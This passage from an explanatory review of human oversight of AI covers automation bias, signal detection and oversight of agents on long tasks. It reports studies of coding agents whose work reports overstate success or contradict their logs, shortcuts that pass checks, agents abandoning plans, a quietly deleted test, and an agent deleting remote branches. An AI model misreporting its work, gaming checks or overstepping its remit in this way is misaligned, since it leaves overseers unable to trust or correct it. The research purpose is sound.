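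In the lenient case, teachers were off by about 1.9 points with a colleague's mark and 1.8 with an algorithm's, which is not a reliable difference. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the harsh case. However, an analysis of both cases together found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

Low sensitivity is an unlikely explanation, since the checklist made the right mark easy to work out. Goulas and colleagues interpret the result as reluctance to override the AI, which in signal detection terms is a higher criterion. This is plausible, but all the suggested marks were wrong, so there could be no false alarms, and without them we can't calculate sensitivity or criterion. Some teachers may also have read the checklist less carefully when they thought an algorithm had done the marking.

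Most of the remaining error had little to do with AI, since teachers were still 1.39 points out when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark. Perhaps any suggested mark acts as an anchor, or perhaps some teachers thought the work deserved less than 8. A group that marked the work without a suggestion would have helped to separate these explanations.

The teachers' reasons are also unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect in the harsh case to teachers seeing the AI as more competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. In Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou stresses the low ratings, saying "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Stated trust was also a poor guide to how closely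 the résumé screeners followed the AI.

Unlike the teachers, who were given the evidence, many overseers have to look for it themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, presented at the AAAI conference on AI, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions with two possible answers each. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw the answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, they gave a final estimate.

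The model was right on 75% of the questions and the participants on 73–74%, so their research made them no more accurate than copying its answers would have. Half of the participants also received a list of questions from the model to guide their research, but this did not help. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions accompanying the model's wrong answers would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

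On average, participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not much. If they overruled 10% of the right answers, for example, they must have overruled about 24% of the wrong ones to reach their overall accuracy, which would give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 1.

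Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. That can justify a little more confidence. Suppose an answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, and research turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding no contradiction lowers the chance that the answer is wrong to 22% (a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or 0.84), while finding one raises it to 57% (a likelihood ratio of 4). Across many wrong answers, someone who weighed the evidence correctly would lose confidence on average, because the occasional contradiction would lower their confidence much more than finding none would raise it.

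The participants' confidence rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing or too little to the evidence they found. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. That explanation is reasonable, but others are possible. The model gave only 12 wrong answers, and the websites that a layperson could find and understand may have been misleading on some of those questions. Every participant also saw the model's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it.

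These participants were doing something close to an overseer's job, since they had to decide whether to believe a system's answers. But they didn't know the subjects, and a surgeon would presumably have found more of the contradictions.

### When deferring gives better answers

People can also defer too little and overrule systems that are right. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to have either a radiologist or the AI handle each case alone.

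A wider review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which Recchia and colleagues summarise, covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but tended to beat both when the people were better.

A reviewer with fixed habits would produce the same pattern. Suppose someone overrules 24% of a system's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, as in the example above, and each question has two possible answers:

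| System's error rate | Accuracy if the reviewer always defers | Accuracy with the reviewer's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 64% |
| 25% | 75% | 74% |
| 5% | 95% | 87% |
| 1% | 99% | 89% |

The reviewer helps only if the system is wrong more than about 29% of the time. A reviewer who knew that the error rate was 5% could do better by demanding stronger evidence before overruling the system. But if d′ is 0.6 and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion would be about 5, so in practice the reviewer would never overrule the system.

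Partial deference can also work well. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, participants exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot when they ended up with the right answer, and did best when they exchanged none. This suggests many answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest.

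Suppose a person can answer 30% of the questions, gets 95% of those right, and defers to the system on the rest. If the system is right 75% of the time on both groups of questions, the overall accuracy is 81%. If the system is right 97% of the time, the overall accuracy is 96.4%, slightly worse than the system alone. In both cases, the person catches none of the system's errors on the 70% of questions they can't answer. As Recchia and colleagues point out, this strategy therefore stops providing meaningful oversight as systems become more capable.

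### When deference stops being oversight

If always deferring gives the best decisions, an organisation has a good reason to let the system decide. But a person's approval would not then count as a safeguard, because an overseer who always defers has a hit rate of zero and lets every faulty output through, as if nobody had looked.

The argument for deferring also depends on knowing how accurate the system is. Recchia and colleagues knew that their model was right 75% of the time because experts had verified the answers. An overseer who accepts every answer gathers no such evidence and would not notice if the system got worse. Somebody else would have to check a sample of outputs to know whether deferring was still better.

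The system may also be more accurate by a measure that leaves out fairness. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI that discriminated was also the best at predicting applicants' performance. Most professionals would have earned more money by always following it, but their decisions would also have reproduced its bias in favour of men.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. In every 100 answers, the reviewer who lowers a system's accuracy from 95% to 87% still catches about 1 of the 5 wrong ones, but overturns 9 or 10 right ones. That reviewer still does more good than harm if a missed error is more than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm, as a missed bleed may well be.

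## Supervising agents through long tasks

The people in those experiments reviewed one answer at a time. An AI agent carries out a chain of actions, each building on earlier ones, and usually ends with its own summary of the work. Its overseer has to decide which parts of the work and summary to examine, and when.

### How an early mistake spreads

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. At step 2, the agent's command to move into the repository failed without an error message, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. Over steps 7 to 22, it wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when it tried to add the finished site to the repository and got an error because the folder it was working in wasn't a repository.

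This was one of 1,184 failed runs the team examined, from seven AI models working on a computer's command line. The median run lasted 27 steps. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive mistake by step 7 and was past recovery by about step 12, but half showed no sign of trouble until about step 16. "Past recovery" means only that the agent never recovered. A person who looked at the website task at step 23 could probably have rescued it by moving the pages.

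The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably fail less often, but longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that the agent never corrects, about 40% of 50-step tasks and 63% of 100-step tasks will contain at least one.

Stopping the agent at its first mistake would be a poor rule, because 71% of the successful runs also contained at least one error, which the agent then corrected. The agent's response to error signals is a better cue. Agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones, so ignoring every signal was about eight times as common in the failed runs.

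The log of a failed run often contains evidence of the mistake. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the log contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The AI model that annotated the logs could see each failed run in full, so the contradictions were probably easier to spot than they would have been during the run.

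Zhao and colleagues tested how hard it is to spot trouble during a run. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the first part of each run and asked whether the run was already past recovery. It identified 18% of such runs when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures while recovery was still possible. A person might do better, but would also need to know what the task requires.

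### The agent's report as evidence

An overseer who returns to a finished task usually starts with the agent's summary. The summary is weak evidence about some faults because it can repeat the mistake that caused them. For example, an agent that has mistaken one folder for another may well report that it built a website in the right one.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans, actions and final reports in a public collection of 5,851 real programming sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. That figure mostly shows that the reports are short, because the study matched each claim to at most one action. Four claims could therefore cover no more than 7% of 59 actions.

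More worryingly, they also found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what the agent had done (a correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse, since it compares only sequences of broad action types, such as reading or editing files. Still, a reviewer who checks the report against the plan may find that the two match in the very sessions where the agent did something else.

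Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection against the logs and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. They also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success.

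Many of the misleading reports described real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version. Sorting out a challenged claim took 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of agent time on average, with medians of 3 turns and 5.6 minutes. The minutes exclude the time users spent reading and thinking.

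A passing test adds little evidence that work is sound if faulty work often passes too (see the section on single judgements). The tests that agents write for themselves seem to have this weakness. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program one after another, compared agents at the same stage of the same task. Their work passed a hidden set of tests 53% of the time when the agent's own last test had passed, and 48% of the time when it had failed. The odds of passing the hidden tests were therefore only 1.2 times as high after a pass as after a failure.

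False reports may be much rarer than unsupported claims. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups on small programming jobs, each with a shortcut that would make the job look finished. Most set-ups never claimed to have finished a job after taking the shortcut. But each had only 12 chances to do so, so a set-up with no false reports could still have a true rate as high as 22%.

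A second AI system can compare the report with the log. The detector that Yang and colleagues built caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and flagged 2% of the faithful ones, for a d′ of about 3.1. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60% and flagged 4%, for a d′ of about 2.0. The detector had an advantage because the same team designed its categories and labelled the test claims. Both versions could search the log, which a developer who reads only the summary doesn't see.

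### Finding defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find faults in an agent's work when nothing points to them. Their 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python skill as intermediate, each did six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect but passed the supplied checks in another, and visibly failed the checks in the third.

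Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, they learned how their three solutions had done.

They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so neither figure is a general detection rate. The improvement may have come from practice, or from learning that the tasks contained traps. Developers rarely get such prompt and complete feedback on what they missed.

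Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent defect. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they left one unfixed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they fixed the defect.

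Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so five more minutes would not necessarily have exposed the other defects. Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by their keyboard activity could therefore underrate the careful ones. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

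The researchers also traced how far each attempt at checking got:

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 defects) | Round 2 (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

Participants fixed one more defect in each round by other routes, such as editing the code directly.

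Some participants facing silent defects reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to check. In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a cancelled charge would have been more relevant, but it would also have missed the defect because the code handled cancellations correctly. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, since the total should be zero.

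The participant then had to notice that the total was wrong. In five cases across all the tasks, someone produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it.

Most of the losses came from checks that were too general. Since almost everyone checked something in both rounds, telling participants to "check the output" would probably have helped little. In the second round, more participants chose relevant tests, and they recognised the defect in 19 of the 20 cases where their evidence exposed it, up from 11 of 15. Programming skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

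The order of the tasks may have mattered too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time. They call the evidence suggestive because the 11 cases came from only six people.

Another of the study's figures is a reason for further caution. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it 39% of the time. If the failure had made people more careful only briefly, the rate should then have fallen back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. If the true rate were 39%, the chance of one success or none in 11 independent attempts would be about 3.5%. Perhaps one correct task reassured people more than the failure had alarmed them, or perhaps these six people were just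 less likely to find defects.

The paper doesn't report how often participants wrongly suspected correct code, so the second-round improvement may partly reflect a greater readiness to suspect faults.

### Approving actions and rejecting plans

Developers who use agents at work have to limit how much attention they give them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, in mid-2025. These developers set limits on the agent beforehand, drafted plans with it and reviewed its work afterwards, but they rarely watched it while it ran.

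Reviewing was slow because the developers hadn't written the code. Each correction also meant another review, since the agent might have changed something else. Some developers still read every line of code that mattered. Others judged the work by the plan, took passing tests as proof, skimmed, or, when they didn't know the subject, trusted the agent. Judging by the plan is risky because agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. The developers mostly delegated small tasks, so they may have had less need to watch than someone whose agent runs for hours.

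Users also scrutinise plans more than single actions. In Anthropic's August 2026 figures, mentioned earlier, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. An earlier Anthropic article put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

The level of description may explain part of the gap. Users can compare an agent's plan with what they wanted, but a prompt shows only one command, which can look fine even when the agent has misunderstood the task. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). The agent started deleting branches on the remote server, but the user may have meant only local copies. A deletion command would have looked like what the user had asked for, while a plan that mentioned the server would have made any misunderstanding easier to see.

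The stakes also differ, since a bad plan can waste hours while most prompts probably concern harmless commands. Rejecting only 3% of prompts could therefore be about right. But users have to read a prompt to know whether its command is harmless, and the paid testers in Anthropic's controlled study approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, which encourages them to click through without much thought. The number of prompts also makes the 3% rejection rate for prompts hard to compare with the 39% rate for plans. If a task brings up 16 prompts and the user has an independent 3% chance of rejecting each one, the user will reject at least one in 39% of tasks, the same as the rate for plans. With 50 prompts, that figure is 78%. Users may therefore object to an agent's actions in at least as many tasks as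 they object to its plans.

Users may also reject a plan that has no faults because they have thought of a new requirement, and asking for changes takes little effort before the work has started. These figures also don't show how many bad plans and actions users let through. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by planting the same fault in a plan for some users and in a prompt for others, and varying how many prompts come before the fault.

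Many users have already cut down the number of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to permit almost anything. A narrower approach would be to ask only about actions the user can't undo. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, 0.3% of actions matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. Prompting only for these would mean about one prompt every five sessions, but the list would miss other harmful actions, like sending confidential data to an outsider.

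### Agents in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there were testing whether coding agents could do ordinary scientific analysis in a way that scientists would accept. The report divides oversight into steering before the work, real-time monitoring during it, and auditing afterward.

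In the auditing case, the agent had to compare the speeds of fruit flies with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they traced how the agent had reached the result. The same method could have given a badly wrong answer with a less typical fly.

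Such tracing can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages while answering a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

The lead researcher monitored the analysis with a simple graph of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, a scientist can see at a glance that an earlier step has gone wrong.

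The same graph can look normal even when every label is off by one video frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one, and doesn't adjust the numbering. Somebody has to compare individual labels with the video to catch this fault.

The graph is a good example of a cue that quickly exposes one kind of fault. But the laboratory's researchers didn't watch the agents continuously, so the graph doesn't show that people can keep up with an agent in real time.

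In the steering case, the debate was about how much of the method to put in the instructions. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, but left it free to make mistakes such as relying on a single fly. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps and ready-made code. This could prevent the mistakes the scientists had foreseen, but it took more of their time and might leave the agent so little to work out that the test no longer measured its ability. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but cost more to run.

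Passi and Singh describe cases from one laboratory in detail but do not count them, so their study shows how each practice can fail but not how often.

### What each kind of check can catch

The website task shows how much depends on where an overseer looks. The table lists what each kind of check could have caught in that task, assuming that the overseer was paying attention:

| Kind of check | What it could have caught | Main weakness |
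|---|---|---|
| Instructions beforehand | The wrong folder, if they told the agent to confirm its location | Someone has to foresee the fault |
| Approving the plan | Nothing, if the plan was to build the site in the repository | It can't expose mistakes in carrying out a sound plan |
| Approving each action | Pages going into the wrong folder, from step 7 | The user approves each command before seeing its result |
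| Watching the agent work | The wrong folder, from step 3, if the watcher checked the location | The log showed no error until step 23 |
| Reading the agent's summary | The failure, if the agent reported it | The summary may repeat the agent's mistake |
| Testing the result | The missing site, at the end | It doesn't show what went wrong |
| Auditing the log | The failed command at step 2 and its consequences | It comes too late to prevent them |

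Someone watching live would have had little evidence of the mistake at step 2. The command printed nothing, but a command that changes folders normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so the lack of output didn't show whether it had worked. Displaying the current folder at step 3 would have shown this. If that check takes half a minute and finding the mistake at step 23 wastes 20 minutes, the check saves time on average when more than 2.5% of tasks go wrong this way.

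Testing the result works well for the website, because the site is either in the repository or not. It failed for the fruit flies because the agent reached an acceptable answer by an unacceptable method. Auditing the log could expose both faults, but it takes the most reading and happens last. A team could audit a sample of tasks and use what it finds to write better instructions and tests for the rest.

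Using several kinds of check helps most when they miss different faults. Approving the agent's plan and then reading its summary is a weak combination, since both may describe what the agent meant to do. Approving the plan and then testing the result is better, because the test depends on what the agent actually did. The overseer should choose the test, or at least know what it covers, since an agent that has misunderstood the task may repeat the mistake in its own tests.

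## What overseers are shown, and when

An overseer could have caught the website agent's mistake at step 3 if the screen had displayed the current folder. The people who design an oversight screen influence which faults an overseer can find, because they decide what evidence the screen shows, what it highlights, how it helps the overseer interpret that evidence, and whether the overseer sees the system's answer before forming a view.

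### Putting the evidence within reach

Gaube and colleagues list several ways to make cues available, including system logs, access to inputs as well as outputs, and comparison with an outside benchmark. A log can show that an agent quietly deleted a software test. A radiologist who can see the scan can check the CT tool's report against it. A benchmark, such as a colleague's reading, gives the overseer a second answer to compare with the system's.

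Cues are less useful when they are scattered across several programs or appear far from the failure. If someone enters a patient's weight wrongly on admission, the first sign may be a strange drug dose hours later, and the overseer needs a way to trace the dose back to the weight.

A benchmark should also be independent of the system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined each car's photo with its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photo and the specifications. Both assessments came from the same model, and the researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

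| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden agreement | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Visible agreement | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Hidden disagreement | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Visible disagreement | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing the two assessments agree made people more willing to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 0.2 while the criterion rose from 0.4 to 0.8. Accuracy on these cars still rose by 3.8 percentage points, because the advice was usually right. If the advice had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy.

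Agreement is often real evidence outside the experiment, so this finding is not a reason to hide it. But a designer who shows two outputs from one model side by side should expect people to treat them as separate opinions.

### Setting an alarm

An alarm has its own sensitivity and criterion. Suppose a program gives each of the CT tool's reports a suspicion score, with a d′ of 2, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alarm. The share of alarms that are false (one minus the precision of flags) then depends on that threshold and on how many reports are faulty:

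| Alarm threshold (c) | Faulty reports that trigger it | Sound reports that trigger it | False share of alarms, 1% of reports faulty | False share of alarms, 10% of reports faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 95% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 82% | 29% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.1% | 46% | 7% |

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. The share of alarms that are false rises when the CT tool improves. If the vendor cuts the tool's fault rate from 10% to 1%, that share goes from 29% to 82% at the middle threshold, even though the alarm hasn't changed.

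People who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This can be reasonable. If 82% of alarms are false and each takes ten minutes to check, finding one fault takes about 55 minutes on average. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites studies in which people adopted different strategies depending on whether an aid mostly missed things or mostly raised false alarms. A person has reason to doubt the next alarm after many false ones, and to keep looking even when the alarm is silent if it has missed many faults.

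Unreliable cues can also slow people down. In an experiment in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), people sorting shapes into two categories took longer to answer with an aid that was right half the time than with no aid.

Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that aids with a reliability below about 70–75% can be worse than no aid. Reliability here means the share of all judgements that are correct, which is a poor guide to how many alarms are false. At the middle threshold and a 1% fault rate, the hospital's alarm would judge 97% of reports correctly, yet 82% of its alarms would be false.

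### Ranking cases

A more sensitive alarm can lead overseers to find fewer faults. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports are faulty, and overseers have time to check 275 and always spot a fault in a report they check. With the threshold at 1, there are about 275 alarms, so they can check them all and find 50 faults. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises the number of alarms to about 1,650, and if they check 275 of those at random, they find only 14 faults.

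Ranking the reports by suspicion score solves this problem. Overseers who start at the top and stop after 275 reports will find about 50 faults wherever the alarm threshold is set. They still need to sample from the rest of the list, because they could otherwise keep missing a kind of fault that doesn't affect the score.

The aid in the ship-tracking experiment by Patton and colleagues highlighted only the top-ranked suspect. It raised accuracy from roughly 50% to 75%, and people needed about 16 moves per decision instead of 20. But the highlighted ship was the hostile one 87% of the time, so people would have named the hostile ship more often if they had always followed the aid. When it highlighted the wrong ship, they still followed it 71% of the time. They also did worse after losing the aid than before they had it, though this result is based on only two trials per person.

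### Messages beside a mammogram

People can also rely too much on an alarm's silence. For *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 non-experts look for simulated cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. A computer flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so 82% of its alarms were false. Its message appeared beside the image, in one of four versions:

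| | Message only on suspected cancers | Message on every image |
|---|---|---|
| **Definite** | "Cancer Present" or nothing | "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent" |
| **Tentative** | "Cancer Likely" or nothing | "Cancer Likely" or "Cancer Not Likely" |

Overall, participants missed more of the cancers that the computer had not flagged, and raised more false alarms on the images it had flagged. They also missed more cancers when every image had a message. Patterson and Kunar had predicted this because they expected people to search more thoroughly if the computer didn't tell them an image was clear.

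Showing the definite message only on suspected cancers led to the fewest misses overall, with no reliable difference in false alarms, so Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that version in clinics. However, definite wording widened the gap between misses on flagged and unflagged cancers, so fewer misses did not mean less dependence on the computer.

The case for definite wording is weaker than the case for leaving out the all-clear. An image labelled "Cancer Present" had only an 18% chance of containing a cancer, compared with 5% for an unflagged image. Participants got no feedback in the main task, so they couldn't learn how often the message was wrong. Radiologists might learn this over time and start to ignore the message.

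When the tentative label, "Cancer Likely", appeared only on suspected cancers, people missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result, which may have made the definite wording look better by comparison. The experiment also had no group working without the computer, so it can't show whether any version was better than no aid.

Participants reported a cancer in about 50 images on average, while the computer flagged 110, so they must have dismissed more than half of its alarms.

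### When explanations help

Some participants in the used-car experiment also received written explanations of the AI's advice. The explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not reliably change the share of wrong advice that people overruled (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). Sensitivity was about 0.3 in both cases. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the AI had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car.

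Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested a display that let people check how an automated recommender reached its scores. The 193 participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each mission with the recommender's help. It scored the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them, and adjusted the scores for hazards on a map. Everyone saw the map and the final scores, but only half also saw which hazards the recommender had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

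The extra detail helped people use good advice. With it, they both accepted a correct plan and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate in 94% of cases, compared with 88% without the detail. Their correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18.0. But they were no better at rejecting wrong plans. When the recommender was 90% reliable, they rejected 65% of its wrong plans with the detail and 67% without.

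Gegoff and colleagues think people looked less closely at the calculations when the recommender was usually right, though they did not track where people looked. Each person using the reliable version saw at most 12 faulty recommendations, so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative chatbots, cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. A contract reviewer, for example, might benefit from a link to the relevant clause but gain little from a page of reasoning that takes as long to check as the contract does to read.

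Other reviews of earlier experiments give examples of both outcomes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes causal explanations that helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable, and highlights within the question that helped them judge its answers. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations raised trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made them more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right.

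A convincing explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers come with equally convincing explanations. It is like a test that most defective programs pass. A linked source is stronger evidence if it seldom supports a wrong answer, but the overseer has to open the link and check that the source is real.

### Warnings that the AI may err

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments, in which people diagnosed a fictional disease from the proportions of dark and light cells in a sample. The AI was right about 50 of the 60 samples and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same proportions. Participants then classified more samples without it. The table shows their error rates on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong:

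| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: told the AI was 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told the AI was 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

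Warnings seemed to help in the first two experiments. The third experiment repeated the second with an extra group, and showed little benefit from warnings while the AI was giving advice. Emphasising the AI's errors instead of its accuracy may also help, but the difference between the groups given these two framings in the first experiment was not reliable. Warnings are easy to give, but these results suggest that they are a weak safeguard by themselves.

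Knowing the AI's overall error rate did not protect participants. Most people who used the AI in the third experiment noticed mistakes, and those who did estimated that it was wrong about 20% of the time, close to the true 17%. They needed to know which samples it got wrong. A display of the AI's record on similar samples would have shown ten failures out of ten.

Vicente and Matute did not test such a display, and real faults are rarely so tidy. But Mishra and colleagues cite studies in which people got better at telling right advice from wrong when they learned about an AI's patterns of accuracy or how likely a particular answer was to be correct. The display should include the number of cases as well as the success rate, because an AI that made no errors on 20 similar scans could still have a failure rate of about 14%.

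### Stated uncertainty

A confidence estimate is useful if it is accurate and varies between cases. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time. If it attaches "90% confident" to every answer, the overseer learns nothing about which answers to check. If it instead gives 99% confidence for 80 of every 100 answers and 54% for the other 20, and both figures are accurate, about nine of the ten wrong answers will be among those 20. The overseer can then find most of the faults by checking a fifth of the work. But if the tool's confidence is just as high when it is wrong, an overseer who checks only the least confident fifth will miss most of the faults.

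An accurate estimate may still be hard to use. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a study of 16 healthcare professionals who tried an AI scheduling tool in a hospital. Displaying uncertainty made them less confident in their decisions. This would help if their confidence fell mainly when the AI's schedule was poor, but a general loss of confidence could lead them to reject good schedules too. Explanations drew their eyes towards the AI's advice and made them more willing to act on it.

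### Committing to a judgement first

Designers can also change when the overseer sees the system's answer, for example by hiding it until the overseer has recorded their own judgement. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, deliberately interrupting quick acceptance so that people think for themselves. Other forms make the overseer wait for the answer or consider why it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

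In mammography, it seems to matter when readers see the computer's marks. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory studies in which people detected cancers best when they first read the image alone and then looked again with the marks. They did less well when the marks were there from the start.

According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in tasks with a single decision. But three forms of it failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Cognitive forcing was particularly ineffective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

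Good oversight requires people to accept good advice as well as reject wrong advice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a paper on whether AI justifications help people spot errors, notes that cognitive forcing has reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. People may overrule more advice, including good advice, without getting better at telling good from bad, which would be a lower criterion with no gain in sensitivity. The forms of cognitive forcing that reduce over-reliance most also tend to frustrate people most.

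People who commit to an estimate first can still change their minds for bad reasons. The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues committed first, but on average they became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

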